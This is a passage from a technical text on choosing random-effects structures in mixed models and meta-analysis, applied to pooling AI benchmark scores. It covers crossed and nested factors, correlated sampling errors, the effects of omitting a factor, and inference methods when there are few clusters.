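*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives a rule for which random effects a design can support. A factor needs a shift if its members have more than one row each, and a slope for a predictor if they have more than one row at each value of that predictor. In the invented table, each item has two fine-tuned rows and two prompted ones, so the analysis can let the benefit of fine-tuning vary by item. It can't let the benefit vary by model, because no model appears under both regimes and infinitely many values for the models' slopes would fit equally well.

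When each combination of item and set-up has only one row, as in the invented table with its four items and four set-ups, an interaction cannot be separated from leftover error. The point left over in row 1 may mean that model A is especially good at grading item 1, or only that it was lucky with this sample of answers. An interaction term would add sixteen shifts for sixteen rows, each of which already has its own leftover error. The interaction and error variances must add up to about 2 squared points, but a split of 2 and 0 fits exactly as well as 1 and 1. By default, lme4 stops with an error message if a grouping factor has as many members as there are rows.

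This hardly matters for the average, because both variances are divided by sixteen however the total is split between them. Barr's (2013) follow-up paper, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, concludes that analysts can leave out a random slope when each cluster has one row per condition. The split does matter to someone who wants to know whether models have real strengths on particular items. Finding out requires repeated rows for each combination, and the kind of repetition determines what counts as noise. Running the same model again on the same answers measures only the randomness of its output, so the luck of having drawn those answers would still be part of the interaction. A fresh sample of answers to the same question would remove that luck as well.

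### How much structure to include

Even when a design permits many random effects, the data may be too sparse to estimate them. Psycholinguists, who typically have participants and words as crossed factors, have argued about this since 2013, mostly over slopes and their correlations. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, describes two main approaches to slopes but calls including all possible shifts uncontroversial.

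Barr and colleagues recommend including every shift and slope that the design justifies, which is called the maximal structure. They argue that an experimenter who tests each participant under both conditions already knows that participants may differ in how they respond to the conditions, and should not drop the slope because this variation did not show up in a small sample. Experiments are designed to detect average effects, so they have little power to detect slopes. Choosing the structure from the data also gives researchers many decisions to make, some of which may favour the result they want.

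Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 words, with one response per participant and word. When both conditions used the same words and the true effect was zero, specifications with shifts alone produced a significant effect in 44% of experiments with 12 words and 50% of those with 24. The maximal structure did so in about 6%, close to the intended 5%. They also simulated data with no slopes, where the maximal structure should do worst. It lost only a little power (the chance of detecting a real effect), and the loss shrank as the number of words grew.

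In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) considered that loss more serious. They simulated 50 participants responding to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds. When the true slopes were zero, the maximal structure detected the difference in 36% of experiments, compared with 46% for shifts alone. When there was no true difference, the maximal structure gave false positives in 3.0% of experiments, compared with 5.1% for shifts alone. The maximal structure was therefore more cautious than the researcher had asked for, and it missed more real effects as a result.

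Their alternative starts with the maximal structure and removes terms one at a time until the fit becomes significantly worse. They set the significance threshold at 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05, which keeps more doubtful terms. This procedure had more power than the maximal structure when the standard deviation of the slopes was below about 40 milliseconds, and its false-positive rate stayed close to the highest rate the maximal structure reached. With 30 participants and 10 items, the power advantage extended to standard deviations of about 90 milliseconds.

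Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, point out another problem, which is that the number of parameters grows quickly. A shift and n − 1 slopes for one grouping factor have n × (n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. One experiment that Barr and colleagues had analysed had three manipulations with two conditions each, which gives eight random effects and 36 parameters per grouping factor. With participants and items as factors, the maximal structure had 72 parameters, to be estimated from 56 participants and 32 items. The software converged after 39,004 iterations and the estimates looked reasonable, but further analysis showed that four dimensions accounted for all the estimated variation among participants, and five for that among items, of the eight allowed for each. Bates and colleagues ended up with four parameters: a shift for participants, a shift and one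 slope for items, and one correlation.

Both structures led to the same conclusions about the experimental effects, in this experiment and in three others that Bates and colleagues reanalysed. They take this as evidence that the maximal structure is unnecessary, though they accept that conclusions could differ elsewhere. Four experiments is a small sample, and the result doesn't show that shifts alone are enough, since the reduced structure above kept the one slope that clearly mattered.

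Much of the disagreement comes from the sizes of the simulated slopes. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances and the residual variance from the same range, so they were equal on average. In the simulations of Matuschek and colleagues, the largest slope variance was 14,400 (120²), or 16% of the residual variance of 90,000. It was under 2% at a slope standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, where the advantage of the reduced structure ended in the larger experiment. The two sets of results are compatible, because leaving out slopes is dangerous when their variance is large but harmless when it is tiny. Bates and colleagues object, however, that the effects and correlations in Barr and colleagues' simulations were larger than real data usually show.

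Benchmark scores may be closer to Barr's conditions. A score that averages thousands of answers has little leftover error, so even modest differences in how studies respond to a predictor will be large by comparison. But a table with nine studies can't support many slopes across studies, however much the studies differ. A sensible compromise is to keep the slope for the predictor under test and simplify elsewhere. For example, `(1 | study) + (0 + x | study)` in lme4 removes the correlation between shifts and slopes. Barr and colleagues found that removing such correlations left the false-positive rate practically unchanged. Barr's follow-up found that a nearly maximal structure without the slope under test can perform even worse than a model with only shifts.

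Deciding in advance how to simplify the model, step by step, removes some of the freedom that worried Barr and colleagues. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, planned to remove slopes for interactions first, then other slopes for laboratories, then those for infants, and shifts last.

### What pooled scores add

Published scores usually have a known sampling variance: for a proportion correct p on n answers, it is p × (1 − p)/n. With several scores per study, the usual specification has three levels, because it adds a shift for each score to the basic meta-analysis equation:

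dⱼₖ = δ + uₖ + wⱼₖ + rⱼₖ

The new term, wⱼₖ, is the difference between the true value that score j estimates and the average of study k. As before, uₖ is the study's shift and rⱼₖ is sampling error. The metafor formula is `random = ~ 1 | study/row`.

Even with only one row per combination, knowing the sampling variance makes it partly possible to separate chance from real differences. In the invented table, the sampling variance averages 1.0 squared points, and the leftover variance is about 2. If the sampling errors are independent, roughly half of the leftover variance comes from chance in the sample of answers, and the other half reflects real differences, such as a model's particular strength on an item. Item-level data would need repeated measurements to separate the two.

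Three levels are not enough if studies share items. Fernández-Castilla, Maes and colleagues (2018), in *A demonstration and evaluation of the use of cross-classified random-effects models*, add a crossed shift to the equation:

dⱼₘₖ = δ + vₘ + uₖ + wₘₖ + rⱼₘₖ

where vₘ is the shift of the measuring instrument m. They illustrate it with 68 results on gender differences in loneliness, from 57 studies that used seven questionnaire scales between them. Several studies used the same scale and some used more than one, so the factors are partly crossed.

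| | Studies only | Studies crossed with scales |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | −0.052 | −0.038 |
| Standard error | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Variance between scales | – | 0.036 |
| Variance between studies | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Variance within studies (w) | 0.032 | 0.009 |

The difference is statistically significant in the first analysis and far from significant in the second. The last row of the table shows why. Without a shift for scales, most of the variance between scales went into w, which has 68 members. A variance of 0.032 spread over 68 results contributes √(0.032/68), or 0.02, to the standard error, while a variance of 0.036 spread over seven scales contributes √(0.036/7), or 0.07. Seven scales may be too few to estimate their variance accurately, as the paper notes, but the full collection of 27 scales also gave a standard error three times as large with the crossed specification.

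In *The application of meta-analytic (multi-level) models with multiple random effects*, Fernández-Castilla, Jamshidi and colleagues (2020) reviewed published meta-analyses with several random effects and found that few used crossed structures or hierarchies of four or five levels, even where these might have suited the data better.

### Sampling errors that correlate

The equations so far treat the sampling errors of different scores as independent, which is wrong if several models grade the same answers. A test set that happens to contain many badly written answers will lower all the models' scores.

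When two models are scored on the same n answers, the covariance of their sampling errors is (p₁₂ − p₁ × p₂)/n, where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions each model got right and p₁₂ is the proportion both got right. In study 1, model A scored 85% on item 1 and model B scored 71%. If both were right on 68% of the answers, the covariance is 0.38 squared points and the correlation is 0.47. Papers rarely report p₁₂, so analysts usually assume a correlation, ρ, and calculate each covariance as ρ × √(v₁ × v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the sampling variances.

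With ρ = 0.5, this is the covariance matrix for four rows of the invented table, in squared points:

| | Row 1 (A, item 1) | Row 5 (B, item 1) | Row 9 (B, item 1) | Row 2 (A, item 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0.41 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Row 9 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

The diagonal contains the sampling variances. Rows 1, 5 and 9 are scores on the same 2,000 answers, so their errors correlate, even though row 9 comes from a different study. Rows 1 and 2 come from the same study but are scores on different answers, so their covariance is zero, assuming different pupils wrote the answers. Using a single ρ is a simplification, because the errors in rows 5 and 9, which are both for model B, probably correlate more strongly than those of two different models. In metafor, `vcalc(v, cluster = item, obs = row, rho = 0.5, data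 = d)` builds the full matrix from a column `v` of sampling variances.

Williams, Yang and colleagues, in *Modelling approaches for meta-analyses with dependent effect sizes in ecology and evolution*, assume that errors are correlated within studies but not between them, because in their field the overlap usually comes from animals or control groups that one study uses several times. For benchmark scores, the error covariance matrix should instead follow the shared test answers, even across studies. Williams and colleagues report that ecologists have recommended a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 and that some software assumes 0.8. The higher value is impossible for the models above that scored 85% and 71%, because both can be right on at most 71% of the answers, which limits the correlation to 0.66.

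Leaving out the covariances usually does little harm to the coefficients. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, multilevel specifications gave unbiased coefficients with or without them, but including them made the estimated variance components more accurate. Without them, a random effect shared by the same rows can absorb part of the shared sampling error, which then looks like a real difference between clusters. For benchmark scores, this would inflate the item variance. With 2,000 answers per item and a ρ of 0.5, the inflation is about half a squared point, which is negligible next to an item variance of 88. With 100 answers per item, it would be about 10 squared points.

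## Simulations that leave out or misplace a grouping factor

When Fernández-Castilla and colleagues left out questionnaire scale as a grouping factor in their loneliness analysis, the standard error fell from 0.084 to 0.026 and the gender difference became barely significant, with a 95% interval ending at −0.0001. With all 27 scales, the same omission reduced the standard error from 0.024 to 0.008. Researchers can't tell from real data which standard error is right, because they don't know the true difference. In a simulation, they choose the true value and can check each specification against it.

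### How the simulations work

Researchers first choose the true average, the coefficients and the variance components, and decide how the clusters of different factors combine. To imitate the invented table of grading scores, a computer would draw four item shifts with a variance of 88, four set-up shifts with a variance of 53 and sixteen leftover errors with a variance of 2, and add them to an average of 70. It would then fit several specifications to the sixteen scores, perhaps one that includes both items and set-ups and another that includes only set-ups. Researchers usually repeat this with new draws at least several hundred times.

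The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over the simulated tables and the true value. The true standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates over those tables, so researchers can calculate how far the software's reported standard errors typically fall short of it. Coverage is the percentage of the 95% intervals that contain the true value. A standard error that is 13% too small reduces coverage from 95% to about 91%, and one that is half the correct size reduces it to about 67%. Fernández-Castilla and colleagues simulated 1,000 tables per condition and treated any coverage from 94% to 96% as correct, because chance alone produces differences of that size.

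Leaving out a grouping factor hardly biased the coefficients in any of these simulations, as long as the shifts were unrelated to the predictors, because an omitted shift is then as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. However, the standard errors were often badly wrong.

### Crossed factors inside independent studies

Fernández-Castilla and colleagues simulated 1,728,000 meta-analyses, each with 18 or 36 studies. One of their motivating examples is research on stress at work, where a study may report many correlations, each between one source of stress, such as role conflict, and one way of rating job performance, such as a supervisor's opinion. Sources and ratings are crossed within a study. In the simulations, the variances for studies, sources and ratings were each 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, and the sampling variance was 0.05 or 0.10. The number of results per study was similar in some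 meta-analyses and very unequal in others.

The table compares the specifications. "Predictor" here means a feature of the sources of stress, such as whether they concern family life. The standard errors for the average are means over all conditions, and the other entries are ranges.

| Random effects in the specification | Error in standard error of average | Coverage for average | Error in standard error of predictor | Coverage for predictor |
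|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies, sources and ratings (correct) | under 5% | 94–95% | 0 to −5% | 95% |
| Studies and one of the two factors | −10% or −13% | 91–93% | −32% to −61% if sources are missing | 56–81% |
| Studies and rows | −15% | 89–93% | −19% to −36% | 79–89% |
| Studies only | −24% | 84–90% | −36% to −62% | 53–78% |
| Studies only, with cluster-robust errors | −7% | 91–95% | +2% to −11% | 94–96% |

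The usual three-level meta-analysis, which has shifts for studies and rows, gives an interval for the average that is only slightly too narrow, but its interval for the predictor can miss the true value in a fifth of cases. When a specification left out ratings but kept sources, the predictor's standard error was about right. The standard error for a feature of whole studies was within 5% of its true value under every specification.

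These effects are smaller than in the loneliness example, where the standard error fell by more than two thirds, because each simulated study had its own shifts for sources and ratings. Both factors were therefore nested in studies, and the spread between the studies' averages still reflected most of the omitted variance. The loneliness scales, like benchmark items, appear in many studies, so an unusual scale shifts all their results together. If the crossed specification is right for the loneliness data, the narrower 95% interval has coverage below 50%.

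Fernández-Castilla and colleagues also tested the crossed specification on data that did not quite fit it. They simulated 16,000 further meta-analyses with three outcomes whose variances and correlations followed a more complicated pattern. The standard error of the average was still only 2% too small overall, but the estimated total variance was as low as 0.15 in some conditions where the true value was 0.20.

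### Crossed factors that span the whole dataset

Education researchers have simulated factors whose clusters extend over the whole dataset, such as the schools and neighbourhoods that pupils belong to. In *The Impact of Ignoring a Crossed Factor in Cross-Classified Multilevel Modeling*, Kim, Jeong and Hong (2021) generated 500 datasets for each of 144 conditions. Both factors had 30 or 50 clusters, with an average of 20 or 40 pupils per cluster, and each factor accounted for 5% or 15% of the variance.

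Leaving out one factor made the standard error of the mean 22% too small on average (range 10% to 35%). For a predictor that described the omitted factor, the standard error was 58% too small on average and 81% too small in the worst condition. An example of such a predictor would be neighbourhood income in an analysis with random effects only for schools. The sample size for income is then treated as the number of pupils, not the number of neighbourhoods. The standard errors for features of pupils and schools were correct on average.

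Lai (2019), in *Correcting Fixed Effect Standard Errors When a Crossed Random Effect was Ignored*, derived these errors algebraically. In a balanced table, the reported variance of the average lacks exactly the omitted factor's term. For items in the invented table, that term is 88/4, and without it the standard error falls from 5.9 points to 3.7. The omission is serious if the factor has few clusters but matters little if it has very many, because the term shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

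Lai also simulated 5,600 rows in which one factor had 200 clusters and the other only ten. When the analysis left out the ten-cluster factor, the standard error for a predictor describing those clusters was 86% too small in balanced data and 80% too small in unbalanced data. An analyst is in a similar position when using thousands of scores on ten items to test whether one type of item is harder than another.

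Omitting a factor can also make standard errors too large. Luo and Kwok simulated three-level data in 2009, with crossed factors at either the top or the middle level. Omitting a top-level factor made the standard error of the average too small, but it made the standard errors for features of the remaining crossed factor and of the middle level too large. Omitting a middle-level factor made the standard error too large for features of the bottom level. The dissertation *The impact of misspecifying cross-classified random effects models* covers the same two designs.

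The likely reason is that the shifts cancel, as they do in paired comparisons, but the wrong specification still counts them as noise. The same thing happened when the calculation for the gap between models A and B ignored their shared items. Kim and colleagues found no such excess for features of pupils, probably because those features varied at random and were not balanced within clusters.

The level at which a predictor is measured does not reliably show which random effects it needs. Lai analysed the school attainment of 2,310 Scottish pupils from 524 neighbourhoods and 17 schools, with neighbourhood deprivation as the predictor. Random effects for neighbourhoods alone gave a standard error of 0.038, the same as crossed random effects for neighbourhoods and schools. But when Lai simulated 20,000 datasets from the crossed model, the estimates based on neighbourhoods alone had a standard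 deviation of 0.0475, so their standard error was 20% too small. With random effects for schools alone, the standard error was 15% too small. Leaving out schools was worse, even though deprivation is a feature of neighbourhoods, because there were few schools and they differed in how deprived their pupils' neighbourhoods were.

A reader can use Lai's formulas to correct a published standard error without the original data. In the Scottish example, the correction raised the standard error from 0.038 to 0.049, close to the simulated 0.0475. But the reader has to know or guess the variance of the omitted factor and how its clusters overlap with those of the factor in the analysis.

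### Where the missing variance goes

When a model omits a factor, that factor's variance shows up elsewhere in the model. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, the estimated variance between pupils rose by 9% on average and that of the remaining factor by 34%. The dissertation also reports that the estimate for the remaining factor was too high. According to Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, however, Luo and Kwok found that it was too low.

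Lai's formulas show that either can happen, depending on how completely the factors are crossed. Cramér's V measures this. It is 0 if every combination of clusters has the same number of rows and 1 if one factor is nested in the other. When both factors have the same large number of clusters, a fraction of roughly V² of the omitted factor's variance goes to the remaining factor and the rest to the leftover error. School data tend to be far from fully crossed, because children from the same neighbourhood often attend the same school. V was 0.88 for the Scottish schools and neighbourhoods, and 0.95 for the middle schools and high schools in an American survey.

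The invented table is fully crossed, with a V of 0. Removing items from the specification raises the leftover variance from 2 to 89. It also lowers the estimated variance between set-ups from 53 to 31, because the software attributes some of the differences between set-ups to chance variation from the larger leftover error. That error actually produces almost none of the differences, since all four set-ups have the same items.

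With pooled scores, however, the analyst fixes the sampling variance in advance, so it can't absorb the variance of an omitted factor. In simulations by Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, most of that variance showed up in the between-study estimate instead. When the true variance was 0.05 between studies and 0.15 for each crossed factor, leaving out one factor gave a between-study estimate of about 0.13 or 0.14, and the usual three-level specification gave 0.20. An analyst might then look for features of studies to explain this variance, when most of it doesn't come from differences between studies.

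Misplacing a grouping factor also shifts variance from one factor to another. In a second simulation in the dissertation, schools tested pupils repeatedly and some pupils changed schools. When the model nested pupils in schools as though nobody had moved, part of the variance between schools was attributed to pupils, and the standard errors for the average and for the effects of school features were too small. Nesting items in studies is the same mistake when the studies share items.

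Measures of fit can often reveal a missing factor. Kim and colleagues compared the two specifications using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The BIC favoured the crossed specification in every simulated dataset. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a smaller penalty in datasets of this size, did so in about 97% of cases when each cluster of one factor overlapped with only two of the other. However, both factors had at least 30 clusters, and a benchmark table with four or five studies provides much less information for either criterion.

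### Robust errors and fixed effects as substitutes

Cluster-robust standard errors don't require a full description of the correlations, but relying on them can give less precise estimates than specifying the random effects correctly. The method worked fairly well in simulations by Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, where studies were independent of each other. Its results were weakest in meta-analyses with only 18 studies and correlated predictors. For features of the sources of stress, its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was about one and a half to two times that of the correct specification.

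Williams and colleagues ran two simulations with 5,000 repetitions per condition. The first compared four specifications, each with four ways of calculating standard errors. It used 20 or 50 independent studies with 1 to 40 results each. Specifications with random effects for studies and rows had coverage close to 95%, with or without robust standard errors. Those without a random effect for studies had lower coverage, but robust errors with a correction for few clusters raised it to about 95%.

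The second simulation compared six approaches on data in which animal or plant species were crossed with studies, with either 20 studies and 40 species or 50 studies and 100 species. All six approaches had the correct random effects for both factors, and four added robust errors clustered by study. Without robust errors, intervals for the overall average covered the true value about 90% of the time. With robust errors, the intervals were about half as wide. The paper also reports an average coverage of 66–68% but doesn't make clear which intervals it means. The figure fits the robust intervals, since halving the width of an interval with 90% coverage would reduce its coverage to roughly 60%.

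The robust calculation fails here because it combines the residuals of rows in the same study but ignores the correlation between rows that share a species across studies, which the random effects had already captured. In a meta-regression on such data, robust standard errors gave too many false positives for features of species and made the intervals for features of studies and single rows too wide. When Williams and colleagues reanalysed a published dataset on animal behaviour, the robust calculation reduced the standard error of the average from 0.207 to 0.083.

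An analyst whose data include shared benchmark items could make this mistake without warning. The R package clubSandwich stops with an error message if the specification has crossed random effects, but version 4.6 of metafor returns a standard error, and the user has to judge whether it is valid.

To check whether the average for such data depends on the specification, Williams (2025) suggests fitting a simpler model without the crossed factor, with robust errors clustered by study, and comparing its average with that of the model that includes the factor. This check doesn't provide a trustworthy standard error, because the simpler model still assumes that the studies are independent. In one of Williams's examples, 1,007 results came from 43 studies of 125 plant species. The assumption is wrong if many studies use the same species, or the same benchmark items.

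Fixed effects are another alternative. Lee and Pustejovsky (2024), in *Comparing random effects models, ordinary least squares, or fixed effects*, simulated crossed data and compared three ways of estimating coefficients for features of single rows: crossed random effects, ordinary regression and fixed-effects regression, the last two with cluster-robust errors. Fixed-effects regression estimates a separate coefficient for each cluster. Crossed random effects performed best when all their assumptions were true. When the variances were unequal, the other two methods did as well or better, and when the shifts were correlated with the predictors, fixed effects did best. Lee and Pustejovsky recommend fixed effects for both factors if either assumption is in doubt.

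Benchmark scores could easily violate both assumptions. Percentages close to 100 have less room to vary than those around 50. Teams may also fine-tune mainly for items that prompted models find hard, and an analysis with random effects could then attribute some of the items' difficulty to fine-tuning. Fixed effects for items remove this problem because they compare regimes only within the same item. But they make it impossible to estimate the coefficient of anything constant within an item, such as its subject. Fixed effects for studies likewise make it impossible to estimate the effect of a protocol that each study applies to all its rows.

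### How benchmark tables differ

None of these simulations closely resembles a benchmark table. Kim and colleagues had at least 30 clusters per factor, and each factor accounted for at most 15% of the variance. A benchmark table may have ten items, which can differ enormously in difficulty. If the variance components from the invented table applied to ten items and 30 set-ups, the correct standard error of the average would be 3.3 points. Leaving out the items would reduce it to 1.3, and coverage would be just under 60%. Leaving out the set-ups would reduce it only to 3.0. Even with perfectly balanced data, omitting items could therefore cause a much larger error than the 22% average that Kim and colleagues found.

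Benchmark rows can also belong to clusters of items, studies, models and regimes at once, whereas the education simulations crossed only two factors. The studies of species come closer, because species share ancestry. In *Phylogenetic multilevel meta-analysis*, Cinar, Nakagawa and Viechtbauer simulated 158 conditions and compared specifications with and without random effects for ancestry. When species were at least moderately related, only the specification with both independent species shifts and shifts correlated through ancestry had approximately the right coverage. Dropping either kind of shift biased the variance components and made wrong conclusions about the average more likely. AI models also share ancestry, since developers often fine-tune several from one base model. Giving every model an independent shift ignores this and makes the table seem to contain more independent models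 than it does.

Kim and colleagues, Lai, and Fernández-Castilla and colleagues also simulated each predictor with the same effect in every cluster. Their results for row-level predictors may therefore be too optimistic for benchmarks, where fine-tuning may help much more on some items than on others.

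## When there are only a few studies or training regimes

A random-effects model has to estimate how much clusters differ, and four studies or four training regimes provide very little data for that. As a result, the interval can be far too narrow even when the model includes every grouping factor with the right crossing and nesting.

### Three degrees of freedom

The four set-ups in the invented table of grading scores average 62, 66, 74 and 78. Their mean is 70 and their standard deviation is 7.3 points. The deviations from the mean (−8, −4, +4 and +8) must add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. The estimate of the standard deviation therefore has three degrees of freedom. Four training regimes would also provide three, even if the table had sixteen thousand rows instead of sixteen.

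If the shifts are normally distributed, three times the estimated variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and 95% of its values lie between 0.216 and 9.35. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation therefore runs from √(3/9.35) = 0.57 to √(3/0.216) = 3.7 times the estimate, which is 4.1 to 27 points for the set-ups.

An interval for an average has to allow for this uncertainty. The usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors, called the critical value, is right only if the analyst knows the standard error exactly. With an estimate from a few clusters, the critical value comes from Student's t distribution and is larger:

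| Clusters | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Critical value | Coverage if the analyst uses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 12.7 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 3.18 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | 2.36 | 91% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 2.05 | 94% |

The last column applies to an average over clusters of equal size. Software does not always make the adjustment. By default, metafor uses a critical value of 1.96 for multilevel specifications. Setting `test = "t"` alone bases the degrees of freedom on the number of rows, so the critical value stays close to 1.96 when there are hundreds of rows. Adding `dfs = "contain"` bases them on the number of clusters.

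### When the estimated variance is zero

Suppose four studies report 100 scores each, with a standard deviation of 15 points and an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The true variance is 11.25 between studies and 213.75 within them. The study averages would differ somewhat even if the studies were identical, because each average has an error variance of 213.75/100, or about 2.1. To estimate the variance between studies, the software in effect subtracts 2.1 from the variance of the four averages. If the averages happen to be 69, 70, 71 and 72, their variance is about 1.7 and the result is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the software reports an estimate of zero, which is called a singular fit.

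When the between-study variance B is estimated as zero, the variance of the overall average, B/k + W/N, reduces to W/N. The standard error falls to 0.73 points, although the correct value is 1.83. The model still includes a random effect for studies, but the software is again treating the 400 rows as independent.

About 8% of such tables would produce a singular fit with 100 rows per study, and about 40% would with ten. When a table with 100 rows per study gives a singular fit, the 95% interval covers the true average only 57% of the time. Coverage over all tables is still about 94% if the analyst uses the t distribution whenever the fit isn't singular, because those intervals are slightly too wide, but this doesn't help an analyst whose own fit is singular.

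Many analysts respond to an estimate of zero by deleting the random effect. This leaves the standard error unchanged and hides the problem from readers. A zero estimate is also weak evidence that the studies are alike. With averages of 69 to 72, the 95% interval for the between-study standard deviation extends to 4.6 points, and the true value in this example is 3.4.

Calculating the standard error directly from the four averages gives an interval of ±2.1 points instead of ±1.4. This method has 95% coverage over all tables, but coverage falls to about 64% in tables with singular fits, because the four averages there happen to be misleadingly close together. Fully correcting for this requires information from outside the table about how much such studies usually differ.

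A fit is also singular if an estimated correlation is exactly plus or minus one. This often happens when an analyst estimates both shifts and slopes for a handful of studies. Taken literally, a correlation of one means that a study's average score perfectly predicts how much its models benefit from fine-tuning. Four studies are too few to establish that. lme4 prints a warning in both cases.

### Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger

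The t distribution is simple to use when a standard error depends on one variance, but the standard error of the invented table's average depends on several. The average's estimated variance of 35.2 is 22.0 from the four items plus 13.3 from the four set-ups, minus 0.1 for leftover error counted in both. The items and set-ups have three degrees of freedom each, and the leftover error has nine.

Satterthwaite's method approximates the combined degrees of freedom by dividing the square of the total by the sum of each part's square over its own degrees of freedom:

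35.2² / (22.0²/3 + 13.3²/3 + 0.1²/9) = 5.6

The critical value is 2.49, and the interval for the average runs from 55 to 85 rather than from 58 to 82. Each coefficient has its own degrees of freedom. The 12-point gap between fine-tuned and prompted scores has only two, because there are four set-up averages and estimating the two regime averages uses two degrees of freedom, leaving two for estimating the spread around them.

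The Kenward-Roger method makes a similar adjustment. It usually also increases the standard error, which is too small when the estimated variances are treated as known. The R package lmerTest provides both methods for regressions fitted with lme4.

In a balanced table with one grouping factor, Satterthwaite's method has almost the right error rate even with four clusters. In the example with 100 rows per study, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 5.6% of the time, and most of the excess comes from singular fits. With several factors or unequal clusters, both methods are approximations that depend on the estimated variance components. If the between-study variance is estimated as zero, Satterthwaite's formula uses hundreds of degrees of freedom, based on the number of rows, instead of three, based on the number of studies.

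### CR2 and the cluster jackknife

Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. They are calculated from residuals, which are too small on average because the regression line is fitted to the same clusters. In the invented table, the two fine-tuned set-ups average 74 and 78, so the regression line passes halfway between them, at 76, even if the true average for fine-tuned set-ups is different.

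The CR2 correction scales up each cluster's residuals according to how strongly that cluster pulls the line towards itself. The cluster jackknife fits the regression once without each cluster and measures how much the coefficient moves:

variance = (k − 1)/k × sum of (coefficient without the cluster − full coefficient)²

Leaving out each set-up in turn changes the 12-point gap to 14, 10, 10 and 14. Each differs from 12 by 2 points, so the squared differences sum to 16 and the variance is 3/4 × 16 = 12. The standard error is therefore 3.5, compared with 2.4 from the ordinary cluster-robust formula and 2.8 from CR2.

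For a balanced comparison, the error rates follow from the t distribution. The table below assumes that the true effect is zero, that half the clusters use each protocol, and that all clusters are equally variable and have the same large number of rows. The degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one, except in the column for Satterthwaite's method.

| Clusters | Ordinary robust | CR2 | CR2 with Satterthwaite | Jackknife |
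|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 6.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

These are the most favourable conditions possible. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) simulated harder ones in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*. They used 400,000 datasets per condition, with an average of 400 rows per cluster and usually ten coefficients. In one set of simulations, the largest cluster was about seven times the size of the smallest and the predictor had a few extreme values. Even with 84 clusters, the ordinary formula gave false positives in 9.0% of datasets and CR2 in 7.2%, compared with 5.5% for the jackknife. When the predictor was normally distributed and the conditions were otherwise the same, the jackknife was too cautious with very few clusters and accurate from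 about 30.

MacKinnon and colleagues always set the degrees of freedom to the number of clusters minus one, so these results do not rule out CR2 with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom. In their earlier guide, they note that CR2 would be unbiased if the errors within each cluster were independent and had equal variance. Benchmark rows from the same study are unlikely to meet that condition.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

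The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. To test whether a coefficient is zero, the analyst

1. fits the regression with that coefficient fixed at zero and saves the residuals;
2. flips a coin for each cluster and, on tails, reverses the sign of all its residuals;
3. adds the residuals back to the fitted scores to make a new table;
4. fits the full regression to the new table and divides the coefficient by its cluster-robust standard error; and
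5. repeats steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and counts how often the ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real table.

Flipping whole clusters preserves the correlations within them. But four clusters allow only 16 combinations of signs, and reversing every sign gives a ratio of the same size, which leaves at most eight different results. The real table's result is one of them, so the p-value (the proportion counted in step 5) can't fall below 1/8, or 12.5%. The minimum is 6.3% with five clusters and 3.1% with six, so this version of the bootstrap can't produce a significant result at the 5% level with fewer than six clusters. Using more than two multipliers gives more combinations, but it adds no information about how much studies differ.

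MacKinnon and colleagues tested eight versions and generally recommend one that also rescales the residuals in step 1 with a jackknife. In the simulation with an uneven predictor, its false-positive rate was 5.0% with 84 clusters, and it performed very well with about 30 or more.

### Few clusters on one side of a comparison

When each study uses only one protocol, the number of studies in the smaller protocol group matters more than the total number of studies. Suppose again that one of nine equally large studies uses a new protocol. The regression fits that study's average exactly, so its residuals add up to zero and it contributes nothing to the ordinary cluster-robust standard error. If the protocol had no effect, the test would still be significant 47% of the time. CR2 and the jackknife can't be computed here, because the protocol's effect can't be estimated without the only study that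 uses it.

In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, CR2 worked reasonably well only when clusters were the same size and about half of them were treated. The jackknife was more robust. With 24 clusters ranging from 32 to 1,513 rows, its false-positive rate was 6.1% when 12 clusters were treated and 7.8% when six were. With only a few treated clusters, versions of the bootstrap that fix the coefficient at zero rarely gave a significant result. One older, unrestricted version gave false positives in almost 28% of datasets when two of 24 very unequal clusters were treated.

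One cluster can also be large enough to dominate the data. MacKinnon and colleagues simulated data resembling records of American companies, with Delaware, one of 50 clusters, supplying 53% of the rows. The ordinary formula and CR2 gave far too many false positives, while the jackknife's false positive rate stayed below 7% when 20 to 41 clusters were treated. A meta-analysis in which one paper reports half the scores is similar, but it usually has far fewer than 50 papers.

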